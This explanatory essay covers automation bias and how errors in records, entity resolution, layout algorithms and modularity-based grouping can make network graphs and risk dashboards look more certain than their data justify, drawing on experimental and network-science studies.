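# Automation bias and the persuasive power of network graphs and risk dashboards

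## What automation bias is and how a network display is made

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contradictory information, even when that information is correct. Psychologists first studied it mainly in aircraft cockpits, where crews work alongside computers that monitor the engines and recommend actions. The same problem now arises wherever a person has to check what software proposes, as when a radiologist checks a computer's reading of a scan, a fraud investigator reviews a list of suspect accounts, or an official considers a risk score. The output is often shown as a network graph, which draws people, firms or objects as points and the relations between them as lines, or as a risk dashboard, which gathers scores, charts and coloured warnings on one screen. These displays may make results look more certain than the underlying data and models justify,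 and reviewers (the people who must accept, correct or reject what a system shows) may accept them too easily.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an investigator clears a suspect because the software drew no line to him. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence in plain view, as when an investigator opens a case based on a line that joins two different men with the same name.

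Older writing uses the related terms "misuse" and "complacency". Parasuraman and Riley, in a paper on how people use automation, define misuse as over-reliance, which means acting on a system's output when it is wrong. Complacency usually means poor monitoring of a system that mostly works. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) ties complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and reports it in experts as well as beginners.

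### The 1999 experiment

In November 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment titled *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an article in the trade magazine Aviation Today, calls it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the design in more detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

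Eighty students worked at a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed short messages reporting these events and the correct response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail but said the gauges and the map were always accurate. There were 100 events over eight trials. The aid gave no message for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six, so it was right 88% of the time.

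| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid stayed silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The NASA report's discussion puts accuracy on the silent events at 65%, which does not fit its own average of 2.44 missed. Aviation Today's figure of 41% missed does.)

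The omission result is stronger because both groups faced the same six events and only one group had learned to wait for a prompt. The 65% rate of following wrong instructions has no control group, since the unaided group never saw those instructions. It is still high for people who had been told which source to believe. Only one student in the aided group followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

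The last row of the table shows that the aided students did better overall. Skitka points out that they performed almost exactly at the aid's own level of reliability, so their own checking added very little. The participants were students working for course credit, not pilots or analysts, and real investigators rarely have a second source that is right 100% of the time. The experiment also did not test graphs, since the faulty output was a text message and the reliable evidence was a set of drawn gauges.

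### Causes, and explanations as a remedy

Skitka's first explanation for automation bias is that people avoid mental effort, and a computer makes this easier. She adds that people try less hard when they share a task, that they hand over responsibility along with the work, and that they treat the computer as an authority. Her data give some support to the point about responsibility. Among the 39 students who had the aid, the feeling that it had taken over responsibility for the task correlated at 0.66 with the number of wrong instructions followed. The students reported this feeling in a questionnaire afterwards, so the correlation cannot show which came first.

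Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that omission errors with alerting tools may come from complex decision-making under uncertainty, even though complacency seems the natural explanation. A reviewer who knows that a tool usually catches a certain kind of problem has some reason to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that there is no such problem. The mistake may be giving that evidence too much weight.

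*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), published in *AI & Society*, is the broadest source on work with newer AI systems. It reviews 35 experimental studies with a total of 19,774 participants and identifies trust and task complexity as the main factors in automation bias. People accept wrong advice more readily when checking it is hard, when time is short, when their workload is high, and when they see the machine's answer before forming their own.

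Professional experience partly protects against automation bias. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised by Romeo and Conti, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with computer suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The effect of knowing about AI is less consistent. In a study of 9,000 participants, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI over-relied on it the most, while those with almost none tended to reject its advice and those with the most struck the best balance.

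Romeo and Conti conclude that having a system explain itself, the obvious remedy for automation bias, may make it more acceptable to users but often fails to improve their decisions and can reinforce misplaced trust. Some readers take the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. Complex explanations add to the mental load, very simple ones mislead when the advice is wrong, and offering several types did not help people spot errors either. By contrast, in a maze-solving experiment with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce over-reliance under specific conditions. They describe people as weighing effort against benefit, so an easy explanation is worth more to them when the task is hard. The value of an explanation therefore depends on whether it makes the answer easier to check or only makes it look better. Network graphs raise the same problem,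 since analysts often use them to show why an account or a person received a high score.

Not everyone agrees that automation bias is a distinct phenomenon. Three of the 35 studies found no evidence of it. In one of them, Selten and colleagues gave 124 police officers recommendations on incident scenarios, and the officers tended to accept advice that matched their own judgement and doubt advice that did not. This is confirmation bias, which also occurs without computers. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain why people follow wrong advice while expressing reluctance about it. The two explanations often predict the same behaviour from an investigator, since under either one the investigator would accept a graph that confirms an existing suspicion. Their predictions differ only when a wrong graph contradicts what the investigator already thought.

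The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject or discount a system's output even when it is correct. In a study also included in the review, Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it carried an AI label, but still relied on it.

### Trust and reliance

Those radiologists show why trust should be distinguished from reliance. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system or display, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the output. Calibration is how closely people's reliance on an output matches how often it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice, and argues that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

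One reason is that questionnaires measure trust in a system in general, while people rely on it case by case. A reviewer may highly trust a system merely because it tends to agree with her, or distrust one that her job requires her to use. People also describe their own habits inaccurately. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which a cockpit display falsely indicated an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

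The trust questionnaires also have faults. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (Elhamdadi, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) discusses a twelve-item scale that researchers had used in 179 papers by 2019. A later test found that the scale gave higher trust scores when the positive questions came first. The paper also describes a study in which people rated maps for trustworthiness and then chose one to guide a fire engine in an imagined emergency. They did not always choose a map they had rated highly.

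Trust still matters. In a study of 223 dermatologists that Romeo and Conti cover, Küper and colleagues found that trust accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in reliance. That is a large share for one attitude, though it leaves about three quarters to other factors. How well trust predicts reliance also depends on which kind of trust researchers measure. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier work found that a person's general propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI assistance. The paper's hypothesis is that users' current trust in the assistant, reported after the previous problem, will predict reliance better.

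The simplest way round these difficulties is to count behaviour:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown

under-reliance = correct outputs rejected ÷ correct outputs shown

Romeo and Conti report that agreement with incorrect recommendations is the most common measure of automation bias in the studies they reviewed. On this measure, over-reliance in the 1999 experiment was 65%. The share of correct recommendations that reviewers accept is also necessary, because a reviewer who rejects everything has an over-reliance of zero but also rejects every correct recommendation.

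Overall accuracy is a bad measure of over-reliance, which is the share of wrong flags that a reviewer accepts. Suppose a system flags 100 accounts and 10 of the flags are wrong. A reviewer who accepts all 100 is right 90 times, but her over-reliance is 100%. A second reviewer accepts 80 of the 90 correct flags and 2 of the 10 wrong ones. He is right only 88 times, but his over-reliance is 20%. If accepting a wrong flag means a frozen account or a police visit, most people would prefer the second reviewer.

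The count does not distinguish a reviewer who accepts a wrong output because she followed it from one who would have made the same mistake alone, a weakness Raees and Papangelis discuss at length. In most recent experiments, participants therefore give their own judgement first, then see the system's advice and can change their answer. Researchers can then measure how often people who were right at first gave up their correct answer after seeing wrong advice. This is harder to arrange with a network graph, because the reviewer often has no practical way to form a view of several thousand records before the software draws them.

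### From records to a judgement

A network graph consists of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called links. A node may stand for a person, a company, a telephone or a bank account, and a link for a payment, a call, a shared address or almost anything else that two records have in common. Getting from the records to a decision takes four steps.

An insurer's files might contain a claim from "A. Novak, 12 Mill Lane" and another from "Anna Novak, 12 Mill Ln". Software must determine whether both claims come from the same person, a task known as entity resolution. If it finds a match, it merges the two records into one node and links that node to everything either record mentions, such as a garage or a doctor.

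A layout algorithm sets where each node goes on the screen, and a grouping algorithm may divide the network into clusters. The insurer's files contain no positions and usually no groups.

A model or a set of rules gives each node a numerical score, which the display turns into a colour. A risk cluster is a group of nodes shown together as sharing a level of risk, usually in one colour.

**A reviewer judges.** Someone looks at the result and opens an investigation, closes it, or asks for more.

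An early mistake can affect every later step. If A. Novak and Anna Novak are actually mother and daughter, merging them into one node connects the mother's acquaintances to the daughter's. The layout may then place the two circles close together, the grouping algorithm may treat them as one group, and a scoring rule that counts links to suspicious claims may mark people red even though they have never met. The finished display may not show that these results depend on one guess about a name.

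Boley and Sun (2022), in *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty*, describe a similar path for visual analysis in general. Uncertainty enters with the data and grows as software fits the data to a model and turns the model into a picture. Designers can add more when they filter the data and choose how to draw them. Drawing on earlier work by Sacha and colleagues, Boley and Sun argue that an analyst's trust tends to be high both when there is little uncertainty and the analyst knows it, and when there is uncertainty that the analyst is unaware of. These two situations may feel the same to the analyst. Their paper is a survey, and they did not test their argument on analysts.

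### The hypothesis about graphs

The central hypothesis is that a complex network graph leads people to rely on a model's output more than is justified, and more than they would if the same output were shown in a plainer form. Without that comparison, the effect couldn't be attributed to the graph, because automation bias also occurs with text messages and numbers. A reviewer who accepts a wrong graph might have accepted the same error in either of those forms.

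A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to see the same set of outputs, some correct and some wrong, either as a graph or as a table or ranked list with the same information. The researchers would then compare the share of wrong outputs that each group accepted. Higher trust ratings for the graph would not settle the matter, for the reasons already given. If the graph group accepted more wrong outputs, that would support the hypothesis. If its acceptance of correct outputs rose equally, the graph would have made reviewers more likely to accept any output, without making them any better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

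People with the graph could instead reject more of the wrong outputs, because they may see at a glance that a cluster depends on a single doubtful link, which a ranked list would hide.

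## How errors in records become people and links on the screen

A network graph can help a reviewer notice a doubtful link only if it still shows why the link is doubtful. Often it doesn't, because each step between the files and the screen discards details a reviewer would want when checking the result.

### Faults in the records

Police files often contain mistakes. *Criminal Network Analysis and Visualization* (Xu and Chen, 2005) describes three faults in police data on criminal networks. The data are incomplete because criminals hide their contacts, so some people and links never reach the files. They are also incorrect in places, because of typing errors and suspects who lie about who they are. Finally, they are inconsistent when officers enter the same person several times with details that do not match, which makes one offender look like several.

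If a contact between two people is missing from the records, the graph shows no link between them, just as it would if they had nothing to do with each other. A wrong address can link a suspect to a stranger. Duplicate records split one person's contacts among several nodes, none of which looks important.

The consultant Dempsey, in *Social Network Analytics in Policing and Security*, thinks duplicates are unlikely to be an issue in police data, although they are common elsewhere. This seems doubtful, since Xu and Chen needed a special algorithm to match police records that referred to the same person.

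### From a record to a drawn line

The first step is entity resolution, in which software compares two records on details such as name, date of birth and address, adds up the matches, and treats the records as one person if the total passes a threshold. *Assessing the level of merging errors for coauthorship data* (2017) defines two errors that can result: merging errors, which turn two or more people into one, and splitting errors, which turn one person into two or more. After a merge, the screen usually shows a single name, so the reviewer no longer sees that the dates of birth differed slightly or that one record was 15 years old.

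Next, someone has to decide what counts as a link. Police files rarely state outright that two people are associates, as Xu and Chen point out, so analysts use substitutes such as a shared telephone, a payment or an arrest at the same incident. Some substitutes are weak, such as Dempsey's example of a shared pub, which would produce many possible contacts but no real evidence that one drinker knows another. He adds that a "common address" may only mean the same block of flats or the same postcode. Dates matter too, because two tenants who rented the same flat five years apart share an address but may never have met.

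Group events create links especially fast. If the rule joins everyone who attended an event, *n* people produce *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so 20 people arrested at one demonstration would produce 190. These links would appear on the screen as a dense cluster, even though they all came from a single police report.

The type of relation often disappears at this point, and even an accurate link can mean very little. Journalists interviewed for *Staying with the trouble of networks* (van Geenen, Gray and colleagues, 2023) had built databases that mixed links such as "went to school with" and "worked at the same place as", and were left wondering which connections mattered.

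A second threshold sets how much evidence is needed to draw a line. Some systems give each link a weight, but according to Dempsey, much of the network software in policing and security records only whether a link exists. In such software, one payment of £10 and ten years of weekly payments appear as identical lines, while a pair just below the threshold gets no line.

Finally, the software draws the graph. Designers can preserve some of the lost detail, for instance by varying line thickness, and Dempsey argues that systems should always show where they have used an inexact match. Without these cues, the reviewer sees a solid line between two names and has to open the files to learn the connection's age, strength and type.

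### Why a small error rate produces many false lines

Even a detector that is rarely wrong about a pair can put many false links in a graph, because a group contains far more pairs of people than real relationships. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs. Suppose 1,000 of those pairs have a real connection. A detector that finds 90% of the real connections and wrongly links only 0.1% of the other pairs will draw 900 true lines and about 499 false ones, so more than a third of the lines on the screen will be false.

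The general formula is:

false share of lines = (1 − ρ)β ÷ [ρα + (1 − ρ)β]

Here ρ is the share of pairs with a real connection, α is the share of real connections that the detector finds, and β is the share of unconnected pairs that it wrongly links. In the example ρ is only 0.2%, so even a tiny β has a large effect. The table shows the effect of a stricter threshold, assumed to find 60% of real connections and wrongly link 0.01% of the other pairs. It also shows the effect of a larger group in which people have as many real connections as before.

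| | True lines | False lines | False share | Real connections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 900 | 499 | 36% | 100 |
| 1,000 people, stricter threshold | 600 | 50 | 8% | 400 |
| 10,000 people, original threshold | 9,000 | 49,985 | 85% | 1,000 |

The stricter threshold produces far fewer false links but misses 40% of the real connections. As the last row shows, a detector that worked tolerably in one town could be nearly useless across a region, because ten times as many people form roughly a hundred times as many pairs.

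Newman (2017), in *Network structure from rich but noisy data*, found the same effect in real data from 96 university students whose phones recorded when they were near one another. He used eight consecutive Wednesdays, treating each day as a separate observation of every pair. He estimated that only 0.43% of unconnected pairs came near each other on a given day. But only about 3% of pairs had a real connection, and the phones detected those connections on only 42% of days. As a result, 22.7% of the links observed on a given day were false.

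The probability that two students had a real connection was below 10% if they had come near each other on only one of the eight days, but above 90% if they had done so on two or more. A graph that drew a line after a single sighting would therefore be wrong about most pairs who came near each other on only one day.

In a second example, Newman used a survey in which pupils at an American high school named their friends. He estimated that about one in three of the reported friendships did not exist. Some of these cases may reflect disagreement about what a friend is, since the main evidence against a friendship was that the other pupil did not report it.

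### Estimating a network from unreliable data

Nobody had a correct list of the students' relationships, so Newman had to estimate the error rates and the network together. His method starts with guesses for α, β and ρ and uses them to calculate the probability that each pair is really connected. It then recalculates the three rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values converge. The result is a probability for every possible link, which gives much more information than a yes or no.

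The method treats the eight days as independent, but two strangers who attend the same Wednesday lecture will be near each other every week, and the method could easily mistake them for friends. It also needs more than one observation of each pair. With just one, a network with many real connections that the detector often misses can produce the same data as a network with few real connections and many false alarms. This is a serious limitation for investigators, who may have only one record of a supposed contact.

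Later work extends the approach to more kinds of data. *Estimating network structure from unreliable measurements* (Newman, 2018) gives a general version that can also use information such as the strength of links. *Bayesian inference of network structure from unreliable data* (Young, Cantwell and Newman, 2020) handles cases where the size and form of the errors are unknown, and provides public code. *Statistical inference links data and theory in network science* (Peel, Peixoto and De Domenico, 2022) warns that network theory and its applications often develop in isolation, and recommends methods with a sound statistical basis. However, these methods do not help a reviewer if the software removes links below a probability cut-off and draws all the others as certain.

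### How one mistaken merge creates a hub and a bridge

Merging two people's records by mistake can create many false links at once, rather than one at a time. In the insurer's files, treating a mother and daughter as one person joined their two circles of acquaintances.

Suppose two men called David Brown live in the same city. Each has ten acquaintances, and the two circles have never had any contact. If the software merges their records, the graph shows one David Brown with 20 links. He is a false hub who may look like the best-connected person in either circle. He is also a false bridge, because 100 pairs of people (ten in one circle times ten in the other) now appear to be connected through him.

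If one of the first David's acquaintances is a convicted fraudster, the second David appears to know the fraudster personally, and the second David's ten acquaintances appear to be two steps away from the fraudster. Dempsey advises caution about any connection beyond one step, which would protect the ten acquaintances but not the second David. A courier who carried messages between two gangs would look the same on the graph as David does.

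Analysts often measure such positions with centrality scores, which rank nodes by their importance in the network. Degree centrality counts a person's links, and betweenness centrality measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. The merged David Brown scores highly on both.

In *Impact of Entity Disambiguation Errors on Social Network Properties*, Diesner, Evans and Kim (2015) used 101,162 medical papers about the brain to test how much merging errors matter. They built one network with a careful algorithm that compared details such as co-authors, journals and affiliations, and another with a common shortcut that treats authors as the same person if they share a surname and first initial.

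The shortcut reduced the number of authors from 258,971 to 182,421 but the number of links by only 2.4%, because it attached the missing authors' links to the authors who remained. It also reduced the number of separate components (parts of the network with no connection to each other) from 10,182 to 3,100, so the field looked much more closely connected than it was.

The effect on individuals was worse. Diesner and colleagues listed the five most central authors on each of four centrality measures, and the shortcut replaced every one of them. Most of the replacements had Chinese or Korean surnames that many authors share, such as Wang, Lee and Zhang. The careful version also makes errors, but its reported accuracy is up to 98–99%, so those errors can hardly explain a complete change of names. In a police database, the same shortcut would make people with common surnames look like ringleaders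 regardless of what they had done.

In *Resolving Author Name Homonymy to Improve Resolution of Structures in Co-author Networks* (2011), software that made no attempt to separate authors with the same name got about 20% of nodes wrong overall. The estimated error rates were much higher, at 68% and 78%, for the two types of node that link different research groups. This is a problem for investigators, because go-betweens are often the people they most want to find.

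Splitting errors may do less harm to the ranking of prominent people. Diesner and colleagues also studied emails from the energy company Enron, whose chairman, Kenneth Lay, had 26 email addresses. A graph with one node per address would show him as 26 people, but one of his addresses still ranked in the top five on three of the four centrality measures. Lay was not trying to hide, however, and a criminal who deliberately divides his activity among several identities might have no prominent node.

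### What missing and false links do to centrality

In *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006) tested how data errors affect centrality scores by randomly adding or deleting nodes and links in random networks. The scores became less accurate as errors increased, but the decline was smooth and predictable. This is fairly reassuring, since an analyst who knew the error rate could estimate how far to trust the scores.

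Smith and Moody, in *Structural Effects of Network Sampling Coverage I*, removed nodes at random from 12 real networks and found that bias in network measures generally grew with the amount of missing data. Wang (2012), in *Measurement error in network data*, found that most kinds of error tended to distort measures more in networks where a few people have very many links and where people's contacts tend to know each other. Many networks that investigators study probably have these features.

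The effect of missing or false links also depends on the centrality measure. Shvydun (2025), in *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, compared 16 centrality measures on 113 networks, including terrorist groups, street gangs and cocaine smugglers. He added or removed up to 30% of the links, generated 1,000 altered versions of each network for every type of change, and compared the new rankings with the originals. Degree was among the most stable measures. Measures based on betweenness were generally the least stable, because one added or missing link can reroute many shortest paths.

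Even with 30% of links removed, the average correlation between the old and new degree rankings was at least 0.78. This correlation is based on how many pairs of people keep the same order, so if there are no ties, 0.78 means that about 11% of pairs swap places. That may be acceptable to a researcher who wants a general picture of the network, but it is much less acceptable to someone who moves into the top five because of a false link.

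These results call for caution because about 44% of the networks show characters in films, and most have fewer than 100 nodes. Shvydun also notes that networks built from shared events, including some of the terrorist and criminal ones, consist of overlapping dense groups. People who happen to connect two groups then get disproportionately high betweenness scores. An investigator who ranks suspects by betweenness on such a graph is using one of the most fragile measures on data that already exaggerate it.

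In a thesis on networks of company directors, however, Lucchese introduced 15 kinds of data fault, such as misspelled names and false connections, into six networks. Most faults left the networks very similar to the originals and barely affected the communities that the software found. He concludes that such networks are still worth studying, although he too found that the faults affected degree far less than betweenness.

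This is compatible with the work on merged authors, since small, widespread errors may leave the overall shape of a network intact while a few bad merges ruin the ranking of particular people. How much errors matter also depends on the question. *Network Measurement Error and Non-Robustness of Diffusion Estimates* reports that missing even a tiny share of links can dramatically change estimates of how something spreads through a network. A graph may therefore be good enough to describe a criminal market in general but still be a poor basis for choosing whom to arrest.

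### Links extracted by language models

Language models can now extract links directly from text, which saves much manual work but adds another source of error. Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, tested seven models on 15 scanned social registers, which list members of the elite and the clubs they belong to. They combined each model with four programs for turning scanned pages into text, producing 28 graphs per register, and had human-checked lists of the correct memberships for comparison.

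Most of the graphs contained too many nodes. On a register from Rhodesia, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, produced up to 123% more nodes than the correct number, while Claude Sonnet stayed within about 6% of it. In the Denver register, minor spelling errors caused two thirds of the false links that the researchers examined, by turning one person or club into two.

Cai and O'Connor scored each graph by F1, which combines the share of drawn links that are true with the share of true links that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. When F1 was above 0.92, the average error in most network measures was below about 8%. But the number of separate components was 47% too high on average, even in these high-scoring graphs. When F1 was below 0.76, the number of components was 270% too high and the number of communities was 134% too high. The detector in the example with 1,000 people has an F1 of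 0.75, so it would fall in this lowest group.

These graphs broke into separate pieces, whereas the merged author networks looked more connected than they were. An investigator could therefore see several small gangs where there is one if the software mainly splits one person into several, or one large gang where there are several if it mainly merges different people.

Cai and O'Connor also checked whether simulated errors could stand in for real ones. The most common simulations, which add or remove nodes and links at random, did not reproduce even the general direction of the bias. Simulations designed to imitate the observed mistakes came closer to the right direction but exaggerated the size of the bias at least fourfold. This makes the findings of Borgatti and colleagues less reassuring, because the errors they studied were random.

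The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But a social register is an orderly list, and witness statements or intelligence reports are likely to be harder to read correctly. Outright invention accounted for at most 4% of the false links examined in any register. In the Tennessee register, 49% came from attaching a link to the wrong person or club already in the graph. Such mistakes are hard to catch by eye because every name on the screen is real.

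## How layout and grouping algorithms create visible clusters

Even when every name and link on the screen is correct, the layout algorithm determines where each person appears, and the grouping algorithm usually determines which cluster they are placed in. Both algorithms produce a result for any network, including one with no groups.

### How a force-directed layout works

A force-directed layout places nodes by simulating attraction along links and repulsion between all nodes. Fruchterman and Reingold (1991), in *Graph Drawing by Force-directed Placement*, built a classic version from two rules: linked nodes should be near each other, and no two nodes should be too close. They turned the rules into two forces:

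attraction = *d*²/*k*, between linked nodes only

repulsion = *k*²/*d*, between all nodes

*d* is the current distance between two nodes and *k* is the ideal distance. If a linked pair is 2*k* apart, the attraction is 4*k* and the repulsion is *k*/2, so the nodes move together. If they are *k*/2 apart, the attraction is *k*/4 and the repulsion is 2*k*, so they move apart. The forces are equal when *d*³ = *k*³, so a linked pair with no other nodes around it settles at *d* = *k*.

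The program normally starts by scattering the nodes at random. It then adds up the forces on each node, moves all the nodes a little, and repeats the process many times. The largest move it allows shrinks each round, for example from a tenth of the frame's width at the start to zero at the end, so the picture gradually settles. Fruchterman and Reingold admit that their choice of when to stop is guesswork.

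The ideal distance comes from the size of the frame and the number of nodes:

*k* = *C* × √(area of frame ÷ number of nodes)

*C* is a constant that the designers find by trial and error. If *C* is 1, the ideal distance between nodes is 100 pixels when a frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels holds 100 nodes. Adding 300 unrelated people to the insurer's files cuts this distance to 50 pixels, and Anna Novak's node moves closer to the node for the garage she used, although nothing about her has changed.

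### Why distance on the page is a poor measure of closeness

Two people who have never met can appear closer together than two who know each other well. If a man has 12 acquaintances who do not know one another, the forces balance when the 12 form an even circle around him. Each is attracted to him by *r*²/*k*, where *r* is the radius of the circle, and the repulsion from him and the other 11 adds up to 6.5*k*²/*r*. These forces are equal when *r* is about 1.87*k*, which places neighbours on the circle about 0.97*k* apart, or about half as far from each other as each is from the man they both know.

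The layout also depends on the nodes' random starting positions. Suppose a suspect's contacts are all on the left of the screen, but the program first places him on the right, behind a dense crowd of other people. His links pull him to the left, but the crowd pushes him back, and he may come to rest beside people he has no connection with. This is a local minimum, a position that no small move improves even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Fruchterman and Reingold tried several formulas and kept one that gets stuck less often, partly because their nodes can jump over one another. Two runs on the same records can still place the same man beside different people.

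All of this was acceptable by the designers' own standards. Fruchterman and Reingold wanted attractive pictures, with evenly spread nodes, links of similar length and visible symmetry. They did not claim to measure how close people are. They also sped up the algorithm with shortcuts, such as ignoring the repulsion between nodes more than 2*k* apart.

Node positions carry even less information in dense networks. Mertel (2020), in *Why is the graph visualisation not always an ideal way to display network data?*, points out that many of these networks become "hairballs", in which so many links pull on each node that the program can no longer place related nodes close together and unrelated ones farther apart. Vehlow (2017) warns that people see nearby nodes as similar even when their closeness is only a by-product of the layout algorithm.

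### How modularity divides a network into groups

Grouping algorithms work on the links alone and ignore the positions on the screen. Many of them search for the division with the highest modularity, a score for how many links fall inside groups compared with what a random network with the same node degrees would give. The formula is:

*Q* = sum over all groups of [*L* ÷ *m* − (*D* ÷ 2*m*)²]

*L* is the number of links inside a group, *D* is the total of its members' degrees, and *m* is the number of links in the whole network. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group, and the second is the share that would fall there by chance. Every link has two ends, so the network has 2*m* link ends, and the group's share of them is *D* ÷ 2*m*. If the ends were joined at random, the chance that both ends of a link landed in the group would be roughly the square of that share.

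Suppose six people form two triangles. Within each triangle everyone knows everyone else, and a single link joins one triangle to the other, which makes seven links in total. Each triangle has three links inside it. Its members' degrees are 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7, or half of the 14 link ends. With each triangle as a group:

*Q* = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (0.429 − 0.25) ≈ 0.36

Putting all six people in one group gives a score of zero. Moving one of the two people on the connecting link into the other triangle's group gives only 0.12. The division that most people would choose by eye therefore scores highest.

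This can change when the network grows, even if the six people's own links stay the same. Merging the two triangles into one group gains one inside link, worth 1/*m*, but raises the share expected by chance by 49/(2*m*²). The gain is larger once *m* reaches 25. If an investigator adds 18 links between other people to the file, the highest-scoring division will no longer keep the triangles apart. The software would then show one gang instead of two.

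Modularity also puts each person in exactly one group, although real groups may overlap or have vague boundaries, as Vehlow notes. A woman who belongs equally to her family and her workplace will appear in only one of the two groups' colours.

### High scores in networks without groups

A more serious problem is that an algorithm can find high-scoring groups in a network that chance alone created. Imagine seating 100 strangers at random around a large table and drawing a link between each pair of neighbours. Everyone has two links, and there are 100 links in total. Now cut the circle into ten runs of ten people. Each run has nine links inside it and a tenth of all the link ends, so:

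*Q* = 10 × [9/100 − (1/10)²] = 0.80

This score of 0.80 is more than twice that of the two triangles, although the ten groups are meaningless. An analyst who took it as evidence of strong groups would be wrong.

The groups are also arbitrary. Moving every cut five seats along produces ten new groups, each containing half of one old group and half of another, and the score is again 0.80. Five groups of 20 people and 20 groups of five both score 0.75. A program has to display one of these divisions, and the reviewer who sees it may not know that very different ones scored the same or nearly so.

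The problem extends beyond the artificial case of the seating circle. *Improved Visual Saliency of Graph Clusters with Orderable Node-Link Layouts* (Al-Naami, Médoc and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Guimerà and colleagues for the finding that the maximum modularity can be very high even in random networks. This happens because the formula compares each division with what chance would produce on average, but the program tries a huge number of divisions and keeps the best. Even 20 people can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways, and some will score well by luck.

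Many displays use a force-directed layout to position the nodes and modularity to sort them into coloured groups. Both methods use the same links and favour dense patches, so a match between the colours and the clumps on the screen is not independent confirmation of the groups, although a reviewer may read it that way. If a patch is dense by accident, or because of false links in the records, the layout will tend to pull it together and the grouping algorithm will tend to give it one colour.

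### Testing whether the groups are real

Tiago Peixoto distinguishes descriptive from inferential methods of finding groups. A descriptive method, such as modularity maximization, finds the division that best fits a given definition of a group. An inferential method starts from a model of how the links might have arisen and keeps groups only if they explain the links better than a simpler account does. A common model is the stochastic block model, in which the probability of a link between two people depends only on which groups they belong to.

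In the two-triangle example, six people form 15 pairs, and there are 6,435 ways to place seven links among them. A description that doesn't use groups has to pick out the network from all 6,435.

With two groups, the description specifies which people are in which group (31 possible divisions), how many of the seven links fall inside the groups (zero to six), and which pairs are linked. In this case all six pairs inside the groups are linked, so the seventh link must join one of the nine pairs across the groups. That makes 31 × 7 × 9 = 1,953 possibilities. The groups have reduced the number of possibilities by about two thirds, even after counting the information needed to define them.

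This is only mild evidence. If both accounts seemed equally likely at first, the odds would now be about three to one in favour of these two groups. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, even if the picture looks neat.

For the seating circle, the same calculation instead favors the description without groups. There are so many ways to divide 100 people into ten groups that the description with groups has over 60 billion times as many possibilities as the one without. An inferential method would therefore reject the ten groups, despite their modularity of 0.80.

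These methods also have limits. Al-Naami and colleagues point out that some tests judge the whole set of groups at once, so a set can pass even if some of its groups are due to chance. Researchers have begun to test groups one by one, but no standard method exists, and every test depends on assumptions about what a network without groups would look like. Methods also differ in how they define a group. An inferential comparison covers only the explanations that someone has included, and all of them may be wrong.

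The tests also assume the links are correct unless the analyst models errors in them. The group of 20 people arrested at one demonstration, with 190 links from a single police report, would probably pass any of these tests easily. The group would not be a product of chance, but its members could still be strangers.

### How people read the same network drawn in different ways

How much layout affects reviewers depends on how much attention they pay to position compared with links. *Seeing Groups in Graph Layouts* (McGrath, Blythe and Krackhardt, 1996) tested this in an early experiment with 61 graduate students who had just finished a course that dealt with networks in organisations. The students looked at drawings of who often talked to whom and sorted the people shown into up to five groups.

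Three of the drawings showed the same network of 26 bank employees with 93 links. Fieldwork at the bank had suggested that the staff formed two groups, each with its own subculture. One drawing placed the staff in two clusters. Another was similar but moved one person, labelled N, into the cluster where N had no links. The third spread the staff over three clusters, with many links between them.

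| | Two clusters | Two clusters, N moved | Three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the drawing | 31 | 24 | 33 |
| Students who found two groups | 45% | 38% | 9% |
| Average time taken | 73 seconds | 101 seconds | 133 seconds |

When shown the three-cluster drawing, 49% of the students found three groups. Every drawing had the same links, so the difference can only come from the layout.

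The researchers also calculated how often students put each pair of employees in the same group. For every extra 100 pixels between two people, the share of students who grouped them together fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, even after allowing for how closely the links connected them. In the two-cluster drawing, each extra step between two people in the network also reduced the share by 24 points. In the three-cluster drawing, the number of steps made no significant difference, so the students seem to have grouped people almost entirely by where they were on the screen.

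Moving N led students to disagree about where N belonged and made them less consistent about the rest of the network. In the first drawing, four other employees had stood out as links between the two groups. After the move, the extra lines across the middle hid this role. An investigator looking for go-betweens could miss them for the same reason.

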